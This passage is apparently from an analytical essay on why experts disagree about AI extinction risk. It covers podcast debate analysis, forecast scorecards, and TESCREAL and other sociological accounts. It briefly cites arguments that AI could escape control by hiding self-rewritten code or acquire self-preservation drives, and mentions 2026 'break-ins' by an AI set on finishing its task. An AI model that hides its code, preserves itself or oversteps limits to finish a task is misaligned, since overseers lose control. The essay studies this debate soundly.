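Definitions account for the small remainder. Guests stated many facts, so they had many chances to disagree about them. But they did so only half as often as their premises would lead one to expect in the debate about extinction, and less than a quarter as often in the debate about jobs.

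Values mattered more in arguments about relationships, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute Kuyda's measurements but preferred human company. But the sample was small, with 36 optimistic conclusions and 29 pessimistic ones, so the larger role of values could be due to chance.

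### Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy

The researchers' main example compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%. The two men appeared in separate episodes.

LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and that people can manage them by developing AI gradually. He argues that an AI built to manipulate people, for example, would first have to get past each target's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. He adds that new AI techniques spread through the industry so quickly that nobody could keep a decisive lead.

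Yampolskiy concludes that people can't control superintelligence in the long run, and compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. A system that rewrites itself can hide parts of its code elsewhere. Guaranteeing its safety would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. The models added the unstated premise that nobody has ever done this with complex software. Yampolskiy also points out that people can recover from a mistake in cybersecurity, but not from extinction.

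The models identified three root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy. The two men disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast), whether a large number of good AIs would make failures recoverable (a causal claim), and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a failure that nobody survives (which the models classed as factual). Four further disagreements would disappear if they agreed about the speed of progress. None of the disagreements was about values, since both men regard extinction as unacceptable.

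Some of these labels are doubtful. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on every historical case and still disagree about whether the past is a good guide to superintelligence, so that question isn't really factual. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the models' chains of premises and accepted 196 without reservation. That shows the chains were faithful to people's arguments, but not that the models classified the disagreements correctly.

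The two conclusions also conflict less than the models' answers suggested. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, yet airlines manage the risk very well. Yampolskiy could reply that managing a risk isn't enough if it never goes away and one failure is final. If the chance of losing control of AI were 0.1% each year, the cumulative chance would be about 10% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and 63% over a thousand years. LeCun could therefore be right about this century and Yampolskiy about the next thousand years. The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration differed in much the same way.

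### Facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values

All three studies suggest that people disagree mainly about forecasts and causes. On the podcast, forecasts and causes account for two-thirds of the root disagreements about extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, the groups gave dates four centuries apart for when AI would take over from humans, and they disagreed about whether advanced AI would form aims that lead to extinction. Most of the statements in Field's clusters are also predictions, such as that advanced AI will develop a drive for self-preservation, although the clusters sound like rival definitions of AI as a tool or an agent. The two sides seem to agree about much of what AI can do today.

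Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues as independent support for their view that the dispute isn't mainly moral. This support is weaker than it looks, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked people how likely extinction is, and a person's values shouldn't affect that probability. A study of p(doom) will naturally find differences in forecasts and in beliefs about causes.

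Values matter much more when people decide what to do about the risk. Two people who both put the risk at 5% could disagree about a pause if only one of them counts future generations. People with very different estimates can also agree about policy. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

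The podcast analysis could also miss unusual values. When a guest doesn't state a value, a language model will probably fill in a conventional one, such as the belief that human extinction would be terrible. This would misrepresent an accelerationist who is comfortable with machines replacing people.

Koçak and colleagues don't try to explain why people hold their premises, but they expect new evidence to update forecasts and research to narrow disagreements about causes. This should happen eventually, but the best crux in the adversarial collaboration would close only about 5% of a typical gap by 2030, so agreement may take a long time.

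### Which forecasts have come due

Some AI forecasts can already be checked. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them and included his own mistakes. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he could be expected to enjoy pointing out that other people were too cautious.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
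| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |
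| Large effects on economic growth and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. His own forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most people's but still far too low.

A single mistake about the pace of progress would produce nearly all of these misses, so they aren't independent. They are strong evidence that forecasters misjudged the pace, but much weaker evidence that those forecasters have poor judgment in general.

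Some extinction-risk advocates predicted faster AI progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario they had helped to write. They found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the leap to superintelligence that they had placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expect further slowdowns. Todd estimates that progress ran at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, which he thinks makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

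Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could complete at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Forecasters can therefore treat the questions about test scores and revenue as settled, but how well AI handles long, messy projects is still disputed.

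### Why faster progress doesn't settle the risk

The speed of progress affects only part of the argument about extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups already thought that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of its arrival at 90% and gave a final estimate of 0.12% for the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant's figures were 88% and 20%. If only powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, certainty that it was coming would raise these risk estimates to 0.13% (0.12 / 0.90) and about 23% (20 / 0.88), which would slightly widen the gap.

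This calculation is a little too favourable to the sceptics, because several of them argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough, and an earlier arrival leaves more decades for something to go wrong. If the median sceptic expected everything to happen a century earlier, their estimated chance of a bad outcome before 2100 would rise from 7.6% to about 20%. Todd's results also count against the view of podcast guests who saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, which was the optimists' main argument in ten of the chains that Koçak and colleagues analysed.

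Other arguments for optimism don't depend on speed. Some guests, like Andreessen and Pinker, said that AI lacks harmful drives because it doesn't evolve. A model that solves a famous mathematical problem years early is no more likely to have such drives than one that solves it on schedule. The concerned group's main worry, that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, doesn't depend on speed either, although faster progress leaves less time to learn how.

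People don't even agree about whether very fast progress would be a bad sign. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would raise it, eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it. Some thought such growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others thought it would mean dangerous AI was close.

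## Sociological explanations of the disagreement

The researchers who analysed Lex Fridman's podcast sorted the disputed premises but didn't try to explain why people hold them. Other writers have looked for the cause in the history of the two camps, an assumption both make, the communities people join, and temperament. Andreessen's explanation, that people believe what pays, competes with all of these. A good explanation of this kind should predict who ends up on which side, but it can't show which side is right, since people sometimes reach true beliefs for bad reasons.

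### The TESCREAL account

Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that extinction-risk advocates and accelerationists belong to one movement. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies that they say overlap and share an origin.

| Ideology | Main idea | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve their bodies and minds far beyond present limits | Julian Huxley |
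| Extropianism | Intelligence and life should expand without limit, with free markets to guide them | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI will bring a sudden break in human history | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good they can | William MacAskill |
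| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously when we decide what to do now | Nick Bostrom |

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents Gebru and Torres's full argument, published in 2024, as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. According to Jaiswal (2025), they studied the writings of the movement's leaders, journalists' reports on the money and organisations behind AGI, and histories of eugenics. They found the same people in several of the seven groups, a preoccupation with IQ, and a religion-like belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse. They trace all this to the eugenics movement. Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959.

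In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres writes that both camps hope for a future in which people live forever and trillions of their descendants fill the galaxy, and think AGI is the way to get there. They disagree about whether an AGI built soon would deliver that future or kill everyone first. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres calls the quarrel between accelerationists and effective altruists a "family dispute". On an imagined map of ideologies five feet square, Torres places these two groups about an inch apart and researchers who study AI's present harms three feet from both.

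People on both sides have said similar things. Verdon told an interviewer that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things". Arc points out that Yudkowsky and Soares still think a safe superintelligence would be desirable in the end, and the protester in San Francisco who wanted a "glorious transhumanist future" back presumably agrees. Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, though probably to annoy Gebru and Torres.

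### The Extropian mailing list

The history partly supports Gebru and Torres. The Extropians were transhumanists who began to organise in 1988 and ran an email discussion list through the 1990s. Globaia, which has published a digest of the TESCREAL paper, lists Bostrom and Yudkowsky as active members in that decade. The economist Robin Hanson was also on the list. He later argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would improve, and he opposes slowing AI down.

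Some of the Extropians' principles resemble Verdon's views. The Extropians held that pessimism is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Verdon says that fear of AI brings about what people fear. They also wanted free individuals and markets, rather than governments, to steer the future. The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, recalls "extropy", the Extropians' word for the opposite of entropy.

Yudkowsky's career is the best evidence for a common origin. As a teenager he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, to build it. He was in a hurry partly because he expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity first. He also assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. The most famous extinction-risk advocate was therefore once more or less an accelerationist, and accelerationists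 still share one of his reasons, that delay has its own dangers. In the early 2000s he decided that a machine could be extremely intelligent and care about nothing that people value. He spent years looking for a way to make AI safe before concluding that nobody should build superintelligence yet.

Some people have funded both AI development and warnings about its risks. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, was an early investor in DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

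But the dates contradict part of Torres's account. Torres writes that some members of the movement began to worry "as the AGI finish line got closer". Bostrom listed a takeover by superintelligence among the existential risks in 2002, and Yudkowsky changed his mind at about the same time, when AGI was still far off and computers couldn't reliably tell a cat from a dog. Yudkowsky was persuaded by an argument, from which Hanson drew much less alarming conclusions.

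A shared origin also can't explain a disagreement by itself. It may explain why Yudkowsky and Verdon both talk about the stars, but not why Yudkowsky wants to ban superintelligence and Verdon wants to hurry to build it.

### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Many people in the debate never belonged to this intellectual family. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers in ordinary academic and industrial research and became worried late. On the other side, LeCun has a similar background, and Pinker thinks effective altruists went wrong when they started talking about digital minds. Andreessen is a mixed case. The list of patron saints in his manifesto includes Kurzweil and Verdon's pseudonym, but free-market economists such as Hayek and Friedman are much more typical of it, and he could have written most of the manifesto without having heard of cosmism.

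If futurist ideology drives the race to AGI, as Gebru and Torres claim, companies without that ideology should be less interested in AGI. The Chinese company DeepSeek also says it aims to build AGI, and nobody has traced that aim to American futurists. Torres could fairly reply that DeepSeek joined a race that OpenAI and DeepMind had started, but then competition explains a good deal of the race. Torres does accept that Microsoft and Google also want profits.

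Torres also gives two definitions of the label in the same article. A TESCREAList is first someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle, and later anyone with links to more than one of its ideologies. Under the first definition, any two TESCREALists must share at least one ideology, since each holds at least four of the seven. Under the second, they may share none, as with a longtermist who is also an effective altruist and a cosmist who is also a transhumanist.

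Ozy Brennan makes a similar complaint in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon get very strange. Republicans and Democrats would likewise seem similar to a medieval peasant, because both think people should choose their leaders by voting. But Brennan says that Torres treats everyone who believes one of the seven ideas as if they believed all of them. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

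Torres is a former longtermist who knows the movement from the inside but also has an old quarrel with it. Brennan thinks the disagreement is about facts. On this view, whether people worry more about AI than the climate depends on whether they expect AI to kill everyone within 30 years, whatever their philosophy.

The connection to eugenics gives the account much of its moral force but explains the disagreement least, because it applies equally to both camps. It also doesn't discredit what either camp says about AI. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the idea of correlation, which researchers of every political persuasion still use. If people in either camp hold racist views today, those views are objectionable, and Gebru and Torres quote some ugly examples.

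Gebru and Torres's best argument about AI doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a product against its purpose, so they can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems with narrow, well-defined uses. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that nobody can test an AGI properly. Torres is also closer than Verdon to Yudkowsky on whether AI research should continue. Brennan notes that Torres, like Yudkowsky, would support stopping it, perhaps permanently.

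Like Gebru and Torres, Ethan Zuckerman uses the acronym critically in Prospect, but he thinks that doomers and accelerationists both sincerely believe they could affect countless future lives. His version of the account seems about right, because it describes the background of many early participants quite well and doesn't require anyone to be lying.

### An assumption both camps make

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University argue that the debate between hope and fear hides a more basic disagreement about whether AI will transform society at all. They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists", whether they think it will be good or bad, and those who don't expect one "skeptics". Yudkowsky and Andreessen are both transformationalists in this sense.

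Fisher and Severini rely on the history of ideas. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge announced that a technological singularity was coming. Ten years later he gave three causes for it: accelerating progress, machines that improve themselves, and people's desire to reach it before their rivals. Fisher and Severini find the same pattern in Kurzweil, and in more recent writing by Sam Altman and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

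They say that anyone who expects AGI soon has to assume three things that science can't prove: that intelligence can exist outside biology and people can recognise it, that the distant past is a good guide to the future, and that progress will keep accelerating without running into obstacles that grow faster than people can remove them.

The third assumption is hard to test because a technology that is heading for a ceiling looks exponential at first. The standard S-curve is

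level = ceiling / (1 + e^(−kt))

where t is time, measured from the halfway point, and k sets the speed. Long before the halfway point, this is almost the same as exponential growth. The gap between the two, as a share of the exponential, equals the share of the ceiling that the technology has reached. At 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. At 50%, it is half as high.

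Kurzweil thinks that one S-curve follows another, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis thinks progress will flatten. But Modis has also had trouble predicting ceilings. In 2005, he estimated from early data that internet use would level off at around 72% of people, and in the United States it is now about 92%.

Even cautious writers may have absorbed the assumption from others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of AI, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts. People who go to conferences on AGI tend to expect AGI. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of respondents to the more recent survey came from conferences the pollsters had organised, and that only 31% of the people invited had replied.

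The adversarial collaboration provides better evidence that the assumption is widespread, because its two groups were about equally confident that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. Their estimates of the risk were far apart, however, which shows the limits of a shared assumption. People who agree that powerful AI is coming can still disagree about almost everything that follows. Fisher and Severini knew this and deliberately set aside the question of whether AGI would be good or bad.

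### The assumption after 2026

*Making AI Inevitable* came out in January 2025, and events since then have supported the transformationalists more than the skeptics. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Followers of the philosopher John Searle can still argue, as he did decades ago, that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything. But a machine that proves new theorems without understanding anything could also break into a power station, so the first assumption now looks safe for the purposes of the debate about risk.

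Some skeptics have a better defence than they might seem to. Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that learning from people "will not lead to better than human performance". He was writing about tasks with no good information on what the right outcome is, where an AI has little to learn from except what people did. An AI can practise proofs until it is better than any human teacher because a computer can check them, but nobody can quickly check whether a manager made the right decision. Acemoglu could therefore still be right about much of the economy, even though his claim sounds badly wrong now.

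Whether progress will keep accelerating is also undecided. Fisher and Severini cite a study which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new idea takes more and more work. They think this counts against the transformationalists. But if AI did the work of nine extra researchers for every human one, research effort would be ten times as large, which would make up for about 43 years of decline (13 × log₂ 10). The effect would be much smaller if experiments, factories or regulators slowed the work. Forecasters have also been right that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic growth by now.

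The word "inevitable" is the weakest part of the argument. Fisher and Severini separate "strong" transformationalists, who are certain AGI will come, from "weak" ones, who only think it likely. Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident that somebody could build superintelligence, but they campaign for a treaty to prevent it, and their book's title is conditional. Andreessen and Verdon also act as though AI could be stopped, since they put so much effort into opposing people who want to stop it. The successes of 2026 make it more likely that companies can build much more capable AI, but they don't show that governments must allow it.

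Fisher and Severini add that belief in AGI is partly self-fulfilling, because companies and states that expect it will race to build it first. This is plausible, and it applies to people who fear AI as well as those who are excited about it. OpenAI and Anthropic were both started by founders who worried about what somebody else might build. But belief can only explain why people try to build AGI, not whether they will succeed. Alchemists also believed they could make gold, and they competed for centuries without managing it.

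### The AI safety community

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how the AI safety community forms its beliefs as it recruits and trains its members. They studied four areas: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ideas from effective altruism and longtermism appear in all four. A student might read LessWrong, get advice from 80,000 Hours, and learn to express her worries as a probability. She might then win an essay prize and take a job funded by the same foundation that funded the prize, by which point most of the people who judge her work share her assumptions.

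The same network was involved in some of the studies of this debate, through the Cambridge fellowship that led to Field's survey and Open Philanthropy's part in the adversarial collaboration. Bristow and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the work by Ahmed and colleagues, also report complaints that the community draws heavily on highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds. Their shared background may well affect which problems the community notices, but it can't explain why the two camps disagree, because most of the leading techno-optimists fit the same description.

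If communities shape beliefs, people who join the AI safety community should become more worried about AI than similar people who don't. Worry among members isn't enough to show this, because people who are already worried may be more likely to join. Suppose 20% of young AI researchers are very worried and are ten times as likely as the others to join a safety fellowship. Then about 71% of the fellows will be very worried, even if the fellowship changes nobody's mind. A researcher would have to ask applicants how worried they are before the fellowship and again a few years later, and compare those who joined with those who narrowly missed a place.

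The community's defenders can point out that it pays for criticism. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk, and one of the two top prizes went to an essay that attacked Soares's argument that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment. Some people who worry about extinction also came from outside the community. Hinton was in his seventies and already famous before he said much about extinction, so a fellowship can't have formed his views. The community could have influenced him indirectly, through arguments it had developed and publicised over two decades, but a sound argument would also spread that way.

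The sociologist David Bloor proposed in the 1970s that anyone studying beliefs should explain true and false ones, or popular and unpopular ones, by the same kinds of causes. That rule is useful because hardly anyone has applied it to the AI safety debate. No comparable academic study seems to exist of how investors and start-up founders came to believe that AI is safe.

| In AI safety | Possible counterpart among investors and founders |
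|---|---|
| Forums such as LessWrong | X, podcasts and private group chats |
| Careers advice from 80,000 Hours | Incubators such as Y Combinator |
| Forecasts of when AGI will arrive | Forecasts of revenue and market size |
| Prizes and grants for safety research | Venture capital |

Scholars have studied Silicon Valley's networks for decades. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) traces the optimism of the early internet to a circle of 1960s counterculture publishers. That book long predates the present argument, and journalists have done some of the more recent work. In 2025 Ben Smith of Semafor described private group chats in which Andreessen and other technology leaders had talked politics for years. A founder who hears the same opinions from her investors, her incubator and her friends is in much the same position as the student who reads LessWrong. She may have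 more to lose by disagreeing, since her investors can decline to fund her next round.

The imbalance exists partly because AI safety researchers post long arguments in public, where anyone can study them, while investors make many of their decisions in private meetings. Another reason may be that scholars find a belief in human extinction strange and a belief in profitable technology normal. A reader who knows only the research on AI safety could easily conclude that only extinction-risk advocates have a subculture.

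### Mood and worldview

In a May 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, recounted by Fisher and Severini, Geoffrey Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to disposition and mood. He said he was worried because he was "mildly depressed".

One man's remark about his own temperament is weak evidence, and temperament doesn't explain the timing. Hinton said that month that he had until recently thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. A mood that lasted for decades can't explain a change of mind that took months. Nor can temperament explain Yudkowsky's reversal in the early 2000s, unless his own changed just when he noticed a flaw in his argument.

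Temperament probably affects people's estimates at the margin, but it does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. If it were, extinction-risk advocates should be pessimistic about other things too, and their opponents optimistic. Yet many extinction-risk advocates are enthusiastic about nuclear power, gene editing and space travel, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%.

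The Vox writer Sigal Samuel attributes the disagreement to worldview rather than mood. She compares it to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can be seen as either animal. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the same drawing to explain how scientists on either side of a scientific revolution can see different things in the same observations. The comparison fits the break-ins of summer 2026 well, since Kaplan saw an obedient machine that finished its task, while Yudkowsky saw a machine that would do anything to finish it.

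But most people can see both the duck and the rabbit in the duck-rabbit drawing, and switch between them at will. The participants in the adversarial collaboration could do something similar, since each group described the other's best arguments accurately, but they still disagreed. The drawing also has no correct answer, whereas the question of whether a superintelligence will kill everyone does. Nor do worldviews fully determine what people see, since Hinton and Bengio both changed sides because of evidence, and Kapoor and Narayanan admitted after the break-ins that they had trusted companies too much.

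Hinton and LeCun are the best test of all these explanations because their backgrounds are so similar. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the late 1980s. Both spent decades on neural networks when most of their colleagues thought they were a dead end, both went to work for large technology companies, and they shared a Turing Award with Bengio. Neither was an Extropian. Yet Hinton thinks AI may well wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks an asteroid is more likely to do so.

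LeCun and Hinton disagree partly because they expect different kinds of AI. LeCun thinks language models won't lead to human-level AI, and that engineers will replace them with the submissive kind of system he has proposed. Hinton thinks today's methods are already close to producing something dangerous. He was struck that thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it instantly, which people can't do. He also accepts the instrumental convergence argument. These disagreements concern causes and forecasts, like most of those the three studies found.

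LeCun and Hinton have the same training but expect different kinds of machines, possibly because of what each is working on. LeCun is trying to build the system he describes, so he expects it to succeed and can picture how its safeguards would work. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no rival design. This is only a guess, but it would explain their disagreement better than mood does. It suggests asking what researchers are trying to build, as well as whom they know and how they feel.

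### More than two camps

All of these accounts explain a division between two sides, or between two larger groups that contain them, but some writers think no such division exists.

Bristow and colleagues reject the binary between people who study AI's present harms and people who work on alignment, but much of their reasoning also applies to the one between extinction-risk advocates and techno-optimists. They list nine basic questions on which people disagree, such as whether intelligence is measurable, whether AI companies have too much power, and whether open models are dangerous. If each question had only two answers, there would be 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of opinions. Two camps would describe the debate well only if nearly everyone held one of two sets, and Field's survey found nothing close to that.

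Bristow and colleagues also explain how two camps can form anyway, through what political scientists call ideological sorting. When people feel they have to choose a side, they adopt the rest of its opinions, and those with mixed views fall silent or leave. Newspapers speed this up when they present every argument as a fight. One of the five remedies Bristow and colleagues suggest is to be a "surprising validator", someone who says openly that the other side is right about something. Buterin did this in 2023 when he praised both camps, which may be why both praised him.

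Adam David Long, who wrote *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* in August 2023, thinks the debate has three sides: doomers, boosters, and "realists", who worry about what powerful people and companies will do with AI. On most questions, two of the sides agree against the third.

| Claim | Accepted by | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses serious risks, and boosters play them down | Doomers and realists | Boosters |
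| Extinction shouldn't be a major worry now | Realists and boosters | Doomers |
| Something like AGI could arrive within a few years | Boosters and doomers | Realists |

This explains some otherwise puzzling events, such as a public debate in Toronto in 2023 where Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI is an existential threat, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. LeCun and Mitchell had little in common except their opponents. LeCun said that engineers would solve the problems and that AI would do enormous good. Mitchell doubted that AI would soon be capable enough to threaten anyone's existence, and worried more about disinformation. Long had found both of them persuasive but couldn't reconcile their arguments.

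Readers of Long's post soon found people who didn't fit. Altman and Amodei think that AI could be catastrophic and also that they should build it, so they are partly doomers and partly boosters. Bengio worries about both extinction and concentrated power. Three camps explain who allies with whom better than two do, but some people don't fit either scheme. The realists' position has also become harder to defend since 2023, because recent AI results make it harder to say that nothing like AGI is near. But the realists' worries about power don't depend on that claim, and may become more urgent if it's wrong.

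The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris classifies what people say about AI rather than the people themselves. *VET* (Morris, 2026) uses three dimensions, valence, effectiveness and trajectory, which correspond roughly to whether AI is good or bad, how well it works, and where it's heading. Morris uses them to compare four common stories about AI, which she calls Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. An advantage over a list of camps is that Amodei can tell a hopeful story in one essay and a frightening one in another without having to be classified as an optimist or a pessimist.

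The newest alternative comes from Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani, who set out a position they think the debate has overlooked in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They reject the choice between preparing for superintelligence and defending things as they are. They agree with both camps that AI will change society profoundly and that its abilities will keep growing fast, but they expect the pace of its effects to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence would follow. They also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, and open-ended ones, a view close to what Acemoglu said two years earlier.

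This position does not fit neatly into Fisher and Severini's division, because its proponents expect a transformation but doubt the usual account of how it will happen. It also separates two questions that people often conflate, how much change AI will bring and whether the main danger is losing control of it. Someone can want large reforms of courts, schools and public health because of AI without having an opinion about extinction.

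The quadrant may not have been empty. Its proponents call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI's risks, but Buterin's defensive acceleration already had much the same aim. He differs from them mainly in thinking that superintelligence may come soon enough to make such defences inadequate.
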